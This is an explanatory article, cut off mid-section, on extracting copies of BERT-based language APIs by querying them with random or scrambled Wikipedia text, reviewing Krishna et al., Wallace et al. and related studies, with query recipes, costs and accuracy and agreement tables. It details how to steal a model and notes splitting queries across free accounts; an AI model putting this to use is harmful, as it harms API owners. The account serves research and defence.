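# Extraction and imitation of early commercial language-processing APIs

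## What were these services, and what does copying one mean?

Model extraction means copying somebody else's machine-learning model by sending it inputs, recording its outputs, and training a second model on these pairs until it behaves like the first. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied text classifiers and question-answering models that they had trained themselves as stand-ins for commercial ones. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied the live translation systems of Google, Microsoft's Bing and Systran.

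An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send inputs to such a model and receive its outputs, without giving the customer the model itself. Researchers call this model the victim model.

### What customers sent and received

Google's language service was typical of what was on sale. In July 2019, Google Cloud's *Natural Language* page listed sentiment analysis (judging whether a text expresses positive or negative feeling), entity analysis (identifying the people, places, works and organizations a text names), grammatical parsing, and sorting into more than 700 subject categories. Customers with more specialized needs could also upload their own labeled documents to train a custom classifier.

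These services take in text and return labels and numbers. Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics*, the current guide for developers, uses the Gettysburg Address as an example. The service gives it a sentiment score of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a "magnitude" of 3.6, which measures how much feeling, positive or negative, the text contains. In two sentences about *Lawrence of Arabia*, the service identifies the film as a work of art and T. E. Lawrence as a person, and attaches a probability to each mention.

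The amount of detail in a service's reply matters a good deal to anyone copying it. AWS's *Sentiment* page, which documents Amazon's rival service Comprehend, shows a reply with a verdict, "positive", and the four scores it is based on: 0.950 for positive, 0.031 for mixed, 0.014 for neutral and 0.009 for negative. The verdict alone is called a hard label, and the full list of scores a soft label. A copy can learn more from the soft label because it also shows how close the other answers came. Translation services generally returned only the translated sentence, without probabilities.

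Google charged for language analysis in units of up to 1,000 characters of one document. Google Cloud's *Pricing* page for May 2019 listed the first 5,000 units of sentiment analysis each month as free and the next 995,000 at $1 per thousand, with lower rates after that. A customer who sent 100,000 short sentences in a month would have paid $95. Translation cost more. Wallace and colleagues found that Google charged $20 per million characters in 2020, after the first 500,000 free, so translating the same 100,000 sentences at 100 characters each would have cost $190. Microsoft sold a $6,000 subscription that covered up to a billion characters a month. Translation companies also ran free web pages where anyone could type in a sentence.

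Customers paid these prices to use a model, but each answer also gave them a labeled example. At Google's rate, a labeled sentence cost a tenth of a cent.

### BERT: the public part and the private part

The 2019 attack took advantage of a change in how engineers built language systems. Until then, a company that wanted a sentiment classifier often trained most of the network from scratch. BERT, a network Google researchers released in 2018, split the work into two steps, and only the second needed private data.

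The first step is pretraining. The large version of BERT is a stack of 24 layers that turns a sequence of words into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word. Each vector depends on the whole sequence, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. To train the network, Google's researchers hid some of the words in a large body of ordinary text and adjusted the network until it predicted them well. This takes a lot of computing but no human labeling. The result is a pretrained encoder, which has learned general properties of language but has not yet been trained for a specific task. Google published it for anyone to download.

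The second step is fine-tuning. A company puts a classification head on top of the encoder: a small final layer, often just one, that turns the encoder's vector into a score for each possible answer. In the notation of Krishna and colleagues, somewhat simplified, the finished system is

g(x) = head_φ( encoder_θ(x) ),

where x is the text, θ stands for the encoder's parameters and φ for the head's. At the start φ is random and θ has the published values. The company then trains both together on its own labeled examples, in small steps.

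Fine-tuning changes the encoder's parameters, so they end up private, as do the head's. But a copier can download the same encoder the company started from, add a random head, and train on the victim's answers in place of the company's labeled examples. The copier therefore doesn't have to extract a knowledge of English through the API. Krishna and colleagues suspected that this would make copying easier, and much of their paper tests that suspicion.

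Their term "BERT-based APIs" was largely a plausible guess about the market. Google did not state on its product page which network the service used, and it sold no API for two of the tasks they studied, answering questions about a paragraph and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated prices for those two tasks from Google's rates for sentiment and entity analysis.

### Extraction and distillation

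Put a little more exactly, the copier chooses inputs x₁ to xₘ, sends them to the victim f, and gets back f(x₁) to f(xₘ). The copy is the model f′ that makes the total loss

L(f′(x₁), f(x₁)) + … + L(f′(xₘ), f(xₘ))

as small as training can make it, where L measures how far the copy's answer is from the victim's. The number m is the query budget, which papers often give as a multiple of the size of the victim's training set. A common choice for L is the cross-entropy. If the victim returns a soft label with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the copy assigns q₁, q₂ and so on, the loss on that input is −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …), which pulls every one of the copy's scores toward the victim's. With a hard label only one term is left, −log q for the winning class. The true answer to the question appears nowhere in these formulas. A copy learns the victim's mistakes as readily as the rest. In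 translation research such a copy goes by the name of imitation model.

Readers who know machine learning will recognize the procedure as distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher. Engineers normally use distillation to compress a large model into one small enough to run on a phone. *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?*, Krishna and Papernot's blog post on the BERT study, lists this compression as one difference between distillation and copying, since a copier has no need to shrink the model. The other differences it lists make copying harder. People distilling their own model usually have the teacher's training data, or very similar data, whereas an outsider does not know what the victim model was trained on and must send it other inputs, to which it may respond badly. The outsider may also see only hard labels, without probabilities. Wallace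 and colleagues point out that this rules out the usual distillation losses, which compare whole probability distributions.

Another difference is that the owner of the teacher model has not agreed to the copying. This does not change the mathematics, and the same code would train a student model with or without permission.

Hiding the scores makes a copy less faithful, but the size of the loss depends on the model. In *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) measured this on image classifiers with 10,000 queries each. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the copy matched the victim's answer 77% of the time when trained on soft labels (with scores) and 64% when trained on hard labels (without scores). On handwritten digits, an easier task, the figures were 99% and 96%.

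### Accuracy and agreement

A copy can be judged by its accuracy and its agreement with the victim. Accuracy is how often it gives the correct answer on test data. Agreement is how often it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. Pal and colleagues define agreement as the fraction of test inputs x for which f(x) = f′(x).

Suppose a victim and two copies each judge ten film reviews, of which the first five are really positive and the last five negative.

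| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | | |
| Victim | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | + | 80% | |
| Copy A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | + | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | − | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | 80% | 60% |

Both copies get eight reviews right, so they are equally useful to a customer who only wants reviews sorted. Copy A repeats the victim's errors on reviews 5 and 10, while Copy B gets those two right and makes errors on others. Copy A is therefore much more useful to someone who wants to experiment on a copy to find inputs that the victim gets wrong.

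The example also shows why agreement figures must be read carefully. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on a two-way question must agree at least 60% of the time, because they are both right on at least that share of the inputs. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 68%. Fairly high agreement can therefore arise simply because both models are good at the task, and only agreement above the level expected from accuracy alone is evidence that the copy has picked up the victim's peculiarities. Agreement also depends on the test inputs, since two models that match on ordinary film reviews may disagree on gibberish.

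Question answering needs other scores because each answer is a stretch of text taken from a paragraph and can be partly right. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer) by the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "late November 1915" and the model answers "November 1915", precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8, while exact match is zero. Papers average F1 over all questions and usually multiply by 100. Researchers can also compute F1 against the victim's answer instead of the reference to measure how closely the copy agrees with the victim.

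The usual score for translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It takes the proportions of single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs in the machine's output that also occur in a human reference translation, combines the four proportions as a geometric mean, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. Because a sentence has many good translations, an excellent one that is worded differently from the reference will score poorly, and a score of 32 does not mean that 32% of the sentences are correct. Differences between systems on the same test set are more informative than the score itself. Inter-system BLEU measures how similar two systems are by using the output of one as the reference for the other.

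### Earlier copies, and the trouble with noise

Wallace and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that companies have already been caught stealing models of this sort, citing a February 2011 dispute between Google and Microsoft. According to Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*, Google's engineers had noticed that Bing found the right page for odd misspellings, such as "torsoraphy" for the eye operation tarsorrhaphy, without correcting the spelling. To test for copying, they invented about 100 queries that nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and made Google return an unrelated page for each. From December 17, 2010, about 20 engineers ran these queries at home in Internet Explorer, with the Bing toolbar switched on, and clicked on the results. Within two weeks, Bing was returning the same pages for seven to nine of the queries.

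Microsoft responded the day after the story broke. "We do not copy results from any of our competitors," Yusuf Mehdi wrote in Bing's *Setting the record straight*, adding that anonymous records of users' clicks were one of more than a thousand inputs Bing used. Google's Cutts wrote in *My thoughts on this week's debate* that he did not believe Bing was purely piggybacking on Google.

The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Clicks on Google's results did affect Bing's rankings, most visibly where Bing had no other information to use. But Microsoft collected this data from its own users' browsing, not by sending queries to Google and training a replacement on the answers. The episode is a precedent for one company's outputs leaking into a competitor's product. Google's planted queries were also an early technique similar to watermarking, which puts a deliberate pattern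 in a model's outputs that a copy learns and the owner can later test for.

The work of Pal and colleagues is much closer to what followed. They cite a 2017 study in which Yi Shi and colleagues copied simpler text classifiers, so Krishna and colleagues are not quite right to call Pal and colleagues' work the only earlier attempt on language systems. The models Pal and colleagues copied were small neural networks with a single convolutional layer, which slides filters over three, four or five words at a time and keeps each filter's strongest response. They trained four of these, two to judge film reviews, one to sort news stories and one to sort questions by type. They then copied each using sentences from Wikipedia, seeing only hard labels.

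Pal and colleagues chose most of their queries by active learning, in which the unfinished copy helps select what to send next. They used a tenth of their query budget on random sentences and trained a first copy on the results. They then ran that copy over the remaining pool, which used no queries, and sent the victim a new batch that seemed likely to be informative. One selection rule picked the sentences on which the copy was least certain, and another picked those whose predicted scores were farthest from those already covered. They retrained the copy after each batch and repeated the process. With 30,000 queries, the best copies agreed with their victims on 87% of news stories, 84% and 83% of film reviews in two sets, and 72% of questions. Active learning helped most on the questions, where random selection gave 60% agreement, and only slightly on the shorter film reviews.

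Sending random noise would have been simpler than sending real English sentences, and it had worked in 2016, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues used it on logistic regression and on networks with one hidden layer. But it seemed not to work on deeper networks. Pal and colleagues fed noise images to their CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 12 convolutional layers, and found that most of the answers were "frog". A classifier of handwritten digits was similarly skewed toward 6. A copier who gets "frog" almost every time learns very little about the other nine classes. Each hard label carries about 3.3 bits of information if ten answers are equally common, but only about 0.1 bits if one answer makes up 99% of the replies and the others share the rest. After 100,000 noise images, the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier agreed with the original 10.6% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

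This was the reason to expect random input to fail on a network as deep as BERT. The evidence came mostly from images, and even there it had exceptions. Krishna and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Nicholas Roberts and colleagues in which noise was enough to copy a four-layer digit classifier. Results on text were mixed. Copies that Pal and colleagues trained on 100,000 noise inputs agreed with the victim on only 22% of questions, 36% of news stories and 53% of the longer film reviews, where chance alone would give about 50%. On the shorter reviews, agreement was above 70%, which was lower than with the Wikipedia sentences, but not drastically so. None of these text copies started from a pretrained encoder, whereas the copies of BERT models did when Krishna and colleagues tried random words later that year.

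## How were BERT models copied with random words?

Krishna and colleagues released their study of BERT in October 2019 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They acted as both provider and copier. They first fine-tuned BERT-large on four public datasets to create four victim models, then tried to copy those models without the datasets, by sending inputs and recording outputs.

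The researchers did not query any company's live service, and the prices they report are estimates of what Google would have charged for a similar amount of text. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), a later paper on copying BERT models, calls this setup "simulated experiments".

A program generated a large number of inputs, all in advance and without using the victim model's training data. The copier sent them to the victim and fine-tuned the public BERT-large on the outputs, which included probabilities if the victim was a classifier. Pal and colleagues had instead used the unfinished copy to help choose the next queries. Krishna and colleagues first tried something similar with HotFlip, an algorithm that searches for the small changes to a text that most affect a model's output, but had limited success. Krishna and Papernot therefore describe their attacks as a lower bound on what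 a copier with better-chosen queries could do.

The four tasks have different inputs and outputs. In SST2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In MNLI, it labels pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In SQuAD, it answers a question about a paragraph with a stretch of text from that paragraph. In BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

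### Writing the queries

Krishna and colleagues wrote two kinds of query, RANDOM and WIKI. Both draw on WikiText-103, a large public collection of Wikipedia articles.

For sentiment, the RANDOM program generates a query as long as a Wikipedia sentence, drawing each word with equal probability from the 10,000 most frequent in the collection. The victim classified "identifying Prior destroyers Ontario retaining singles" as negative with a probability of 80%, and "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society" as positive with a probability of 99%. Of the six RANDOM sentiment queries printed in the paper, it classified four as negative and two as positive. The sample is tiny, but these results are very different from those of the image classifier that labeled almost any noise "frog".

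The WIKI program takes a real Wikipedia sentence and replaces every word that isn't among the 10,000 most common with a random word that is. Names are replaced most often, so the resulting sentences are often slightly scrambled. One was "The hamlet was established in Light", which the victim model classified as positive with 99.99% confidence.

Random words alone were not enough for inputs with two parts, because a hypothesis has to relate to its premise and a question to its paragraph. Krishna and colleagues therefore wrote a simple rule for each task.

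For MNLI, the program makes the premise exactly as it makes a sentiment query. To make the hypothesis, it copies the premise and then three times replaces the word at a random position with a random word. In one published example, the premise "wicket eagle connecting beauty Joseph predecessor, Mobile" became the hypothesis "wicket eagle connecting beauty Joseph songs, home". Only two words differ, presumably because the program picked the same position twice. The victim model labeled the pair a contradiction with 99.98% probability, which gave the copier one training example.

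For SQuAD, the WIKI program uses a whole Wikipedia paragraph, unaltered. To write a question, it draws between 5 and 15 words at random from the paragraph, puts a typical opening word such as "What", "Where" or "According" in front, and adds a question mark. For example, it drew seven words from a paragraph about the Allied position at Suvla in the winter of 1915, put "For" in front, and produced "For The proximity to the from untenable more?" The victim model answered "Ottoman forces", which makes some sense because the paragraph opens by mentioning their proximity.

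In the RANDOM version, the paragraph is gibberish as well. The program draws its words according to how often they occur in Wikipedia, so "the" and "of" appear about as often as in ordinary prose. One such paragraph led to the question "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" and the answer "Alumni terrestrial the of of roads Kashyap". BoolQ queries are built the same way, except that the questions start with words such as "is" and "does" and have no question mark.

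### How much the rules mattered

The rules made a large difference to the copies' accuracy. Krishna and colleagues trained MNLI copies on several kinds of sentence pair and tested each on the real MNLI development set, the part of the dataset kept for testing. The table shows the copies' accuracy in percent, compared with 85.8 for the victim.

| Second sentence | First sentence of random words from MNLI's vocabulary | First sentence from Wikipedia |
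|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the first | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Same words, shuffled | 66.6 | 56.1 |
| One word replaced | 76.7 | 72.8 |
| Two words replaced | 77.0 | 74.6 |
| Three words replaced | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Four words replaced | 77.7 | 76.5 |

MNLI has equal numbers of all three labels, according to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), so guessing would score about 33%. The copy learned something even from unrelated pairs, but using pairs that differed by a single word raised its score by about another 20 points.

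The victim almost always labeled unrelated pairs neutral or contradictory, so a copy trained on them saw few examples of entailment. But it generally labeled shuffled pairs as entailment, a known weakness of models trained on MNLI. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) showed that such models, including BERT, tend to predict that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the same words. BERT never gave the right answer for pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". When only a few words are changed, the victim returns all three labels in reasonable numbers.

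The final RANDOM and WIKI versions also restrict the vocabulary to frequent words, and they scored 76.3% and 77.8%. The restriction added almost two points with Wikipedia sentences.

On SQuAD, leaving the opening word and question mark out of the questions lowered the copy's F1 score from 86.1 to 81.7 with Wikipedia paragraphs, and from 79.1 to 71.0 with random ones. Drawing every word in the vocabulary with equal probability, instead of weighting words by frequency, lowered the score from 80.7 to 72.6 for paragraphs of the same lengths. The score fell further, to 52.8, when the questions also lacked the opening word and question mark.

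Using the victim's own training paragraphs, by contrast, helped little. Copies trained on nonsense questions about the original SQuAD paragraphs reached an exact match of 78.1, only one point higher than copies trained with other Wikipedia text. SQuAD's paragraphs also come from Wikipedia, so the gap might have been wider for a model built for, say, medical records.

The programs can run without access to the victim's data, as Krishna and colleagues stress, but their design relied partly on knowledge of that data. The rules use the facts that MNLI pairs share most of their words and that SQuAD questions reuse words from the paragraph, and the researchers chose among the variants by testing copies on the real development sets. An outsider could notice lopsided answers without any real data, but would need at least a small labeled test set to make the finer choices. The replacement words in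 the RANDOM queries for MNLI come from Wikipedia according to the paper's description, but from MNLI's own vocabulary according to its list of variants.

### How good the copies were

The main experiment used as many queries as there were examples in the victim's training set. The table gives accuracy on the original development set and agreement with the victim on the same inputs. Both are percentages, except for SQuAD, where both are F1 scores.

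| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Type of query | Copy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | RANDOM | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| | | | | WIKI | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| | | | | WIKI, hard labels | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | RANDOM | 76.3 | 80.4 |
| | | | | WIKI | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| | | | | WIKI, hard labels | 77.1 | 80.9 |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | RANDOM | 79.1 | 78.1 |
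| | | | | WIKI | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | WIKI | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| | | | | WIKI, hard labels | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | WIKI | 72.7 | 84.7 |

The copy of the sentiment model trained on strings of random words correctly classified 90.1% of real film reviews, three percentage points less than the victim model. On SQuAD, the WIKI copy kept 95% of the victim's F1 score, although it was trained only on nonsensical questions.

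Krishna and colleagues write in their abstract that a copy performs "only slightly worse than the victim model". This description fits sentiment analysis better than MNLI, where the victim misclassified 14.2% of the pairs and the RANDOM copy misclassified 23.7%, two thirds more.

On BoolQ, training on RANDOM queries did not converge, and Krishna and colleagues left the result out of their tables. They suggest that a yes or no carries little information about such a complicated task, and that the victim was not very good to begin with. Always giving the more common answer scores 62.1% on BoolQ, so the victim's 76.1% was an improvement of only 14 points. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced the dataset in *BoolQ*, where their best system scored 80.4% and people scored 90%. The first WIKI copy recovered fewer than five of the victim's 14 points. A copy trained on 50 times as many queries,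 at an estimated cost of $516, recovered almost 11.

The cost estimates are easy to check. The first 5,000 units are free and the rest cost $1 per thousand, so 67,349 short sentences cost $62.35. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* lists the same rates today. Where Google sold no API for a task, Krishna and colleagues assumed that a BERT model of the same size would cost about as much to run and would sell at a similar price. They based the estimates on the lengths of the original training examples rather than the queries they sent, so the estimates are the same for RANDOM and WIKI.

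A copier could have paid nothing for the SST2 queries by spreading them over 14 accounts to stay within the free allowance, if Google did not notice.

### Hiding the probabilities

Krishna and colleagues concluded that returning only the predicted label, without the probabilities, is not a viable defense against copying, even though a copy can learn more from the probabilities. In their test with the WIKI queries, hiding the probabilities lowered the copies' accuracy by only 0.1 points on SST2, 0.7 on MNLI and 0.8 on BoolQ, where agreement with the original model rose slightly.

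The loss had been much larger on Pal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 photographs, likely in part because their copy had only 10,000 queries and had to learn everything about images from the answers. The BERT copies had more queries on two of the three tasks and a pretrained encoder on all of them. Another likely reason is that the BERT victims often gave one label nearly all the probability. If the victim gives entailment 99.9%, the soft label is almost the same as the hard one.

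Krishna and colleagues did not repeat the test with RANDOM queries. Some of the published sentiment examples have probabilities of only 77% or 80%, so hard labels might have lowered the accuracy of copies trained on RANDOM queries a little more.

### Smaller and larger budgets

Krishna and colleagues then varied the number of queries from a tenth to ten times the size of the training set. For comparison, they also trained BERT on parts of the real training data with the real labels. The figures are again accuracy in percent, or F1 for SQuAD.

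| Task | Trained on | 0.1x | 0.5x | 1x | 2x | 5x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Real data | 90.4 | 92.5 | 93.1 | | | |
| | RANDOM | 75.9 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| | WIKI | 89.6 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| MNLI | Real data | 81.9 | 85.1 | 85.8 | | | |
| | RANDOM | 59.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| | WIKI | 68.0 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
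| SQuAD | Real data | 84.1 | 89.0 | 90.6 | | | |
| | RANDOM | 60.6 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| | WIKI | 72.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| BoolQ | Real data | 63.3 | 69.9 | 76.1 | | | |
| | WIKI | 62.1 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 70.3 |

About 6,700 WIKI queries, which would have cost $1.73 at Google's rate, produced a copy of the sentiment classifier that was right 89.6% of the time. Accuracy stopped improving once the number of queries reached half the size of the training set.

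SQuAD copies kept improving with more queries, but the gains shrank. Doubling the RANDOM queries from 1x to 2x added 2.8 points, while doubling them from 5x to 10x added 1 point. At 10x, the RANDOM copy reached 85.8, about the same as the WIKI copy with a tenth as many queries. By Krishna and colleagues' method, the 10x runs would have cost about $1,100 for SQuAD and $2,500 for MNLI, more than the roughly $500 they give for their most expensive attack.

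The copies look less impressive beside models trained on a small share of the real data. A model trained on a tenth of the real MNLI data, about 39,000 pairs, scored 81.9%, which no copy reached even with 3.9 million queries. On SST2, the best RANDOM copy was about as good as a model trained on a tenth of the real sentences. On SQuAD, training on a tenth of the real data worked about as well as using WIKI queries numbering slightly more than half the full training set, or RANDOM queries numbering nearly five times it. A rival who could collect and label a few thousand real examples might therefore have had less reason to copy. Nonsense queries were attractive mainly because they required no real text and no human labeling.

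With only a few hundred queries, the method mostly fails. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) tested it in *MeaeQ* with hard labels, on classifiers they had trained from the 12-layer BERT-base. They sent 191 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences to a hate-speech detector, and the copies agreed with it 45.2% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The figure was the same in nearly all of ten runs, so the copies had probably learned to give one answer to everything. Ordinary Wikipedia sentences seldom resemble hate speech, and the detector could give one of its two answers up to 30 times as often as the other.

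Choosing the sentences more carefully solved most of this. Dai and colleagues used a public language model to pick out Wikipedia sentences that matched the description "This is a hate speech", grouped these by similarity, and sent one from each group. Agreement rose to 75.8% with the same 191 queries.

They also tried random words and report in a footnote that this did "not work well", without giving figures. This need not contradict the earlier study, because their main comparison on SST2 used only 201 to 536 queries, and even with about 6,700, Krishna and colleagues' RANDOM copy scored 17 points below its victim.

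### A second team's results

Nizar and Kobren (2020), both at Oracle, provided stronger support for the method in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*. They needed a copy of a SQuAD model to look for inputs that would fool the original. They used the same query-writing rules and the same budget of 1x, but rebuilt the experiment with a different software library and used BERT-base for both the victim and the copies.

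On 1,000 questions from the development set, Nizar and Kobren's victim model scored 89.9 F1, the WIKI copy 83.6 and the RANDOM copy 75.8. The copies were 6.3 and 14.1 points behind the victim, compared with 4.5 and 11.5 in the original study. The smaller network probably explains much of the difference. When Krishna and colleagues also used BERT-base for both the victim and the copy, their WIKI copy scored 83.0, almost the same as Nizar and Kobren's.

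This was also a simulation, in which the researchers attacked a model they had trained themselves. It shows that the SQuAD result did not depend on one team's software, but it does not show how well the method would work on other kinds of questions.

Nizar and Kobren found that copying worked much worse in one related case, SQuAD 2.0, where a third of the questions have no answer in the paragraph and the model is supposed to recognize them. A victim trained on this version found no answer to most of the nonsense questions, so the copier learned little about how the victim answered the rest. The WIKI copy scored only 57.9 F1. They expected a larger query budget to help but did not try one.

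### In what sense they were copies

The copies did much of the same work as the victim models but, judging by the agreement figures, do not appear to have become identical to them.

On SST2, the victim and the WIKI copy gave the same answer 94.9% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed about 86% of the time. But some reviews are hard for any model, so two classifiers trained independently would also share many errors. SQuAD allows a better comparison, because Krishna and colleagues trained five victims on the same real data, changing only the random starting point. On the development set, these five agreed with one another at 90.4 F1, while the WIKI copy agreed with its victim at 86.6 and the RANDOM copy at 78.1. So on ordinary questions, a copy resembled the victim less than a second model trained on the same data would have.

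The copies agreed with the victim far less on nonsense. Krishna and colleagues generated new queries with the same two programs and gave them to the copies and the victim. The WIKI copy agreed with the victim at 59.2 F1 on new WIKI queries, and the RANDOM copy at 50.5 on new RANDOM queries, even though each had trained on nearly 88,000 queries of the same kind. The five victims, which had never trained on nonsense, agreed with one another at 53.0 on the WIKI queries and 41.2 on the RANDOM queries. So the copies learned only some of the victim's peculiar responses to nonsense.

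Krishna and colleagues call this "poor functional equivalence", a term from Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. That paper separates several possible goals for a copy. The easiest is task accuracy, which requires only that the copy do the job well. Fidelity is harder, since the copy must give the victim's answers, including the wrong ones, on some chosen range of inputs. Agreement measures fidelity. Functional equivalence requires identical outputs on every possible input. Recovering the victim's exact parameters is impossible in general, because different parameters can produce the same behavior. In many networks, for instance, no query would reveal that the weights going into a unit had been doubled and those coming out halved.

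Jagielski and colleagues also prove that functional equivalence can be infeasible for a copier who sees only inputs and outputs. They construct small networks that return zero except in one tiny region of the input space, which the copier would have to find by trial and error. If each input number can take 256 values, a two-layer network of this kind with 30 hidden units can require on the order of 10²⁴ queries. Real classifiers are not built this way, but good scores on a development set still cannot establish that two models are equivalent, because the models may differ on inputs outside the set.

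By these definitions, the SST2 and SQuAD copies came close to their victims in task accuracy and had moderate fidelity on ordinary text. They were good enough for a customer who wanted to sort film reviews or answer questions without paying for each one, but less reliable for predicting how the victims would respond to unusual input.

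## Why could nonsense text teach a working model?

The copies in the 2019 study answered real questions after training on questions that no person would ask. Perhaps the queries were less nonsensical than they looked, and the rules that produced them might have left a faint meaning that both BERT and a patient human reader could detect. Krishna and colleagues tested this with people.

### What human readers made of the queries

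The test used the five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random seed. The researchers picked nonsense questions on which all five gave the same answer, and asked graduate students who knew nothing about the research to answer them. Three students answered each set of 20 questions. The table compares the students' answers with the victims' unanimous answers or, for the real questions, with SQuAD's own answers.

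| Questions | Exact match | F1 | F1 between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 77% | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| WIKI, victims unanimous | 23% | 32.8 | 45.3 |
| RANDOM, victims unanimous | 22% | 31.7 | 29.9 |

Each percentage comes from only 60 answers. The readers matched the victims' answers 14 times on the WIKI questions and 13 times on the RANDOM ones, but they gave the expected answer to real questions 46 times. That gap is too large to be due to chance.

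A match rate of 22% is still much better than guessing, since a paragraph of 100 words contains 5,050 stretches of text. In interviews, the readers said they had looked for words that appeared in both the question and the paragraph, and had chosen a name or other entity as the answer. The victims may have partly done something similar. On the RANDOM questions, though, the readers agreed with one another no more often than they agreed with the victims. Five networks had given the same answer to questions that people interpreted differently, so hidden meaning can explain only a small part of the result.

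### Which queries taught the most

The five victim models agreed at 96.9 F1 on questions from their training set but far less on nonsense. This seems to make the copying harder to explain, because if a victim's answer depends on its random seed, a copy can learn little from it about answering questions.

However, the averages include queries that varied widely in how useful they were for training. Krishna and colleagues sorted a large pool of queries by how closely the five victims agreed on them, then trained copies on different parts of the pool. Copies trained on the queries with the highest agreement did better on real questions than copies trained on the same number of randomly chosen or low-agreement queries. The performance gap between copies trained on high-agreement and low-agreement queries was largest when the training sets were small.

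A likely reason is that the five victims had the same training data and pretrained encoder. An answer that all five give probably comes from what they have in common, while an answer that only one gives is more likely to be an accident of that model's training. A copy trained on thousands of answers can learn the consistent part while the accidents largely cancel out. This would also explain why the copies did well on real questions but often failed to predict their own victim's answers to new nonsense.

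The high-agreement queries may also have been more like real questions. Human readers agreed more on these queries too. For WIKI queries, their agreement was 45.3 F1 when the victims agreed highly and 25.5 when the victims disagreed completely. For RANDOM queries, the figures were 29.9 and 11.7. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. An outsider with access to only one victim also couldn't sort queries this way. Krishna and colleagues suggest measuring agreement between several copies instead, but leave that to later work.

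For sentiment analysis, the consistent part may be the effect of individual words on the score. The victim rated "Treasury constant instance border. v inspiration" as 85% positive, presumably because of the last word. If the RANDOM queries averaged 20 words each, the full set of 67,349 contained each of the 10,000 possible words about 135 times, surrounded by different words each time. A word that regularly raises the victim's positive score will therefore stand out across the set, even though each query is gibberish. Krishna and colleagues did not test this account, but it fits their results. The sentiment copy trained on random words lost only three points of accuracy, while the copies for tasks that depend on how two texts relate lost far more or, for BoolQ, failed to train.

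### The head start from pretraining

A network cannot learn grammar, or how to find an answer in a paragraph, from associations between single words and labels. The public encoder could supply much of that knowledge. To test how much the encoder mattered, Krishna and colleagues replaced it with other networks and repeated the SQuAD attack.

QANet, a question-answering network, starts with 1.3 million random parameters and no pretrained encoder. Krishna and colleagues trained it with and without GloVe, a public table that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. XLNet-large is pretrained, like BERT-large, but stronger on many tasks. The victim was always BERT-large, and the scores are F1 on real SQuAD questions.

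| Training questions | Training answers | BERT-large | XLNet-large | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | SQuAD's own | 90.6 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| Real | Victim's | | | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| WIKI | Victim's | 86.1 | 89.2 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| RANDOM | Victim's | 79.1 | 80.9 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

QANet learned almost as well from the victim's answers as from the correct ones when the questions were real. With WIKI questions, its score fell 20.6 points, from 79.5 to 58.9. BERT-large lost only 4.5 points between real data and WIKI queries.

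This is good evidence that pretraining helps, but QANet also has a different design from BERT-large and is hundreds of times smaller. A network with BERT's design and random starting weights would have isolated the effect of pretraining, but the paper reports no such test. QANet kept about three quarters of its score with the WIKI queries, so it learned something from the victim's answers to nonsense even without a pretrained encoder.

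The choice of encoder also mattered. Using WIKI queries, Krishna and colleagues tried all four combinations of BERT-large and the smaller BERT-base as victim and copy.

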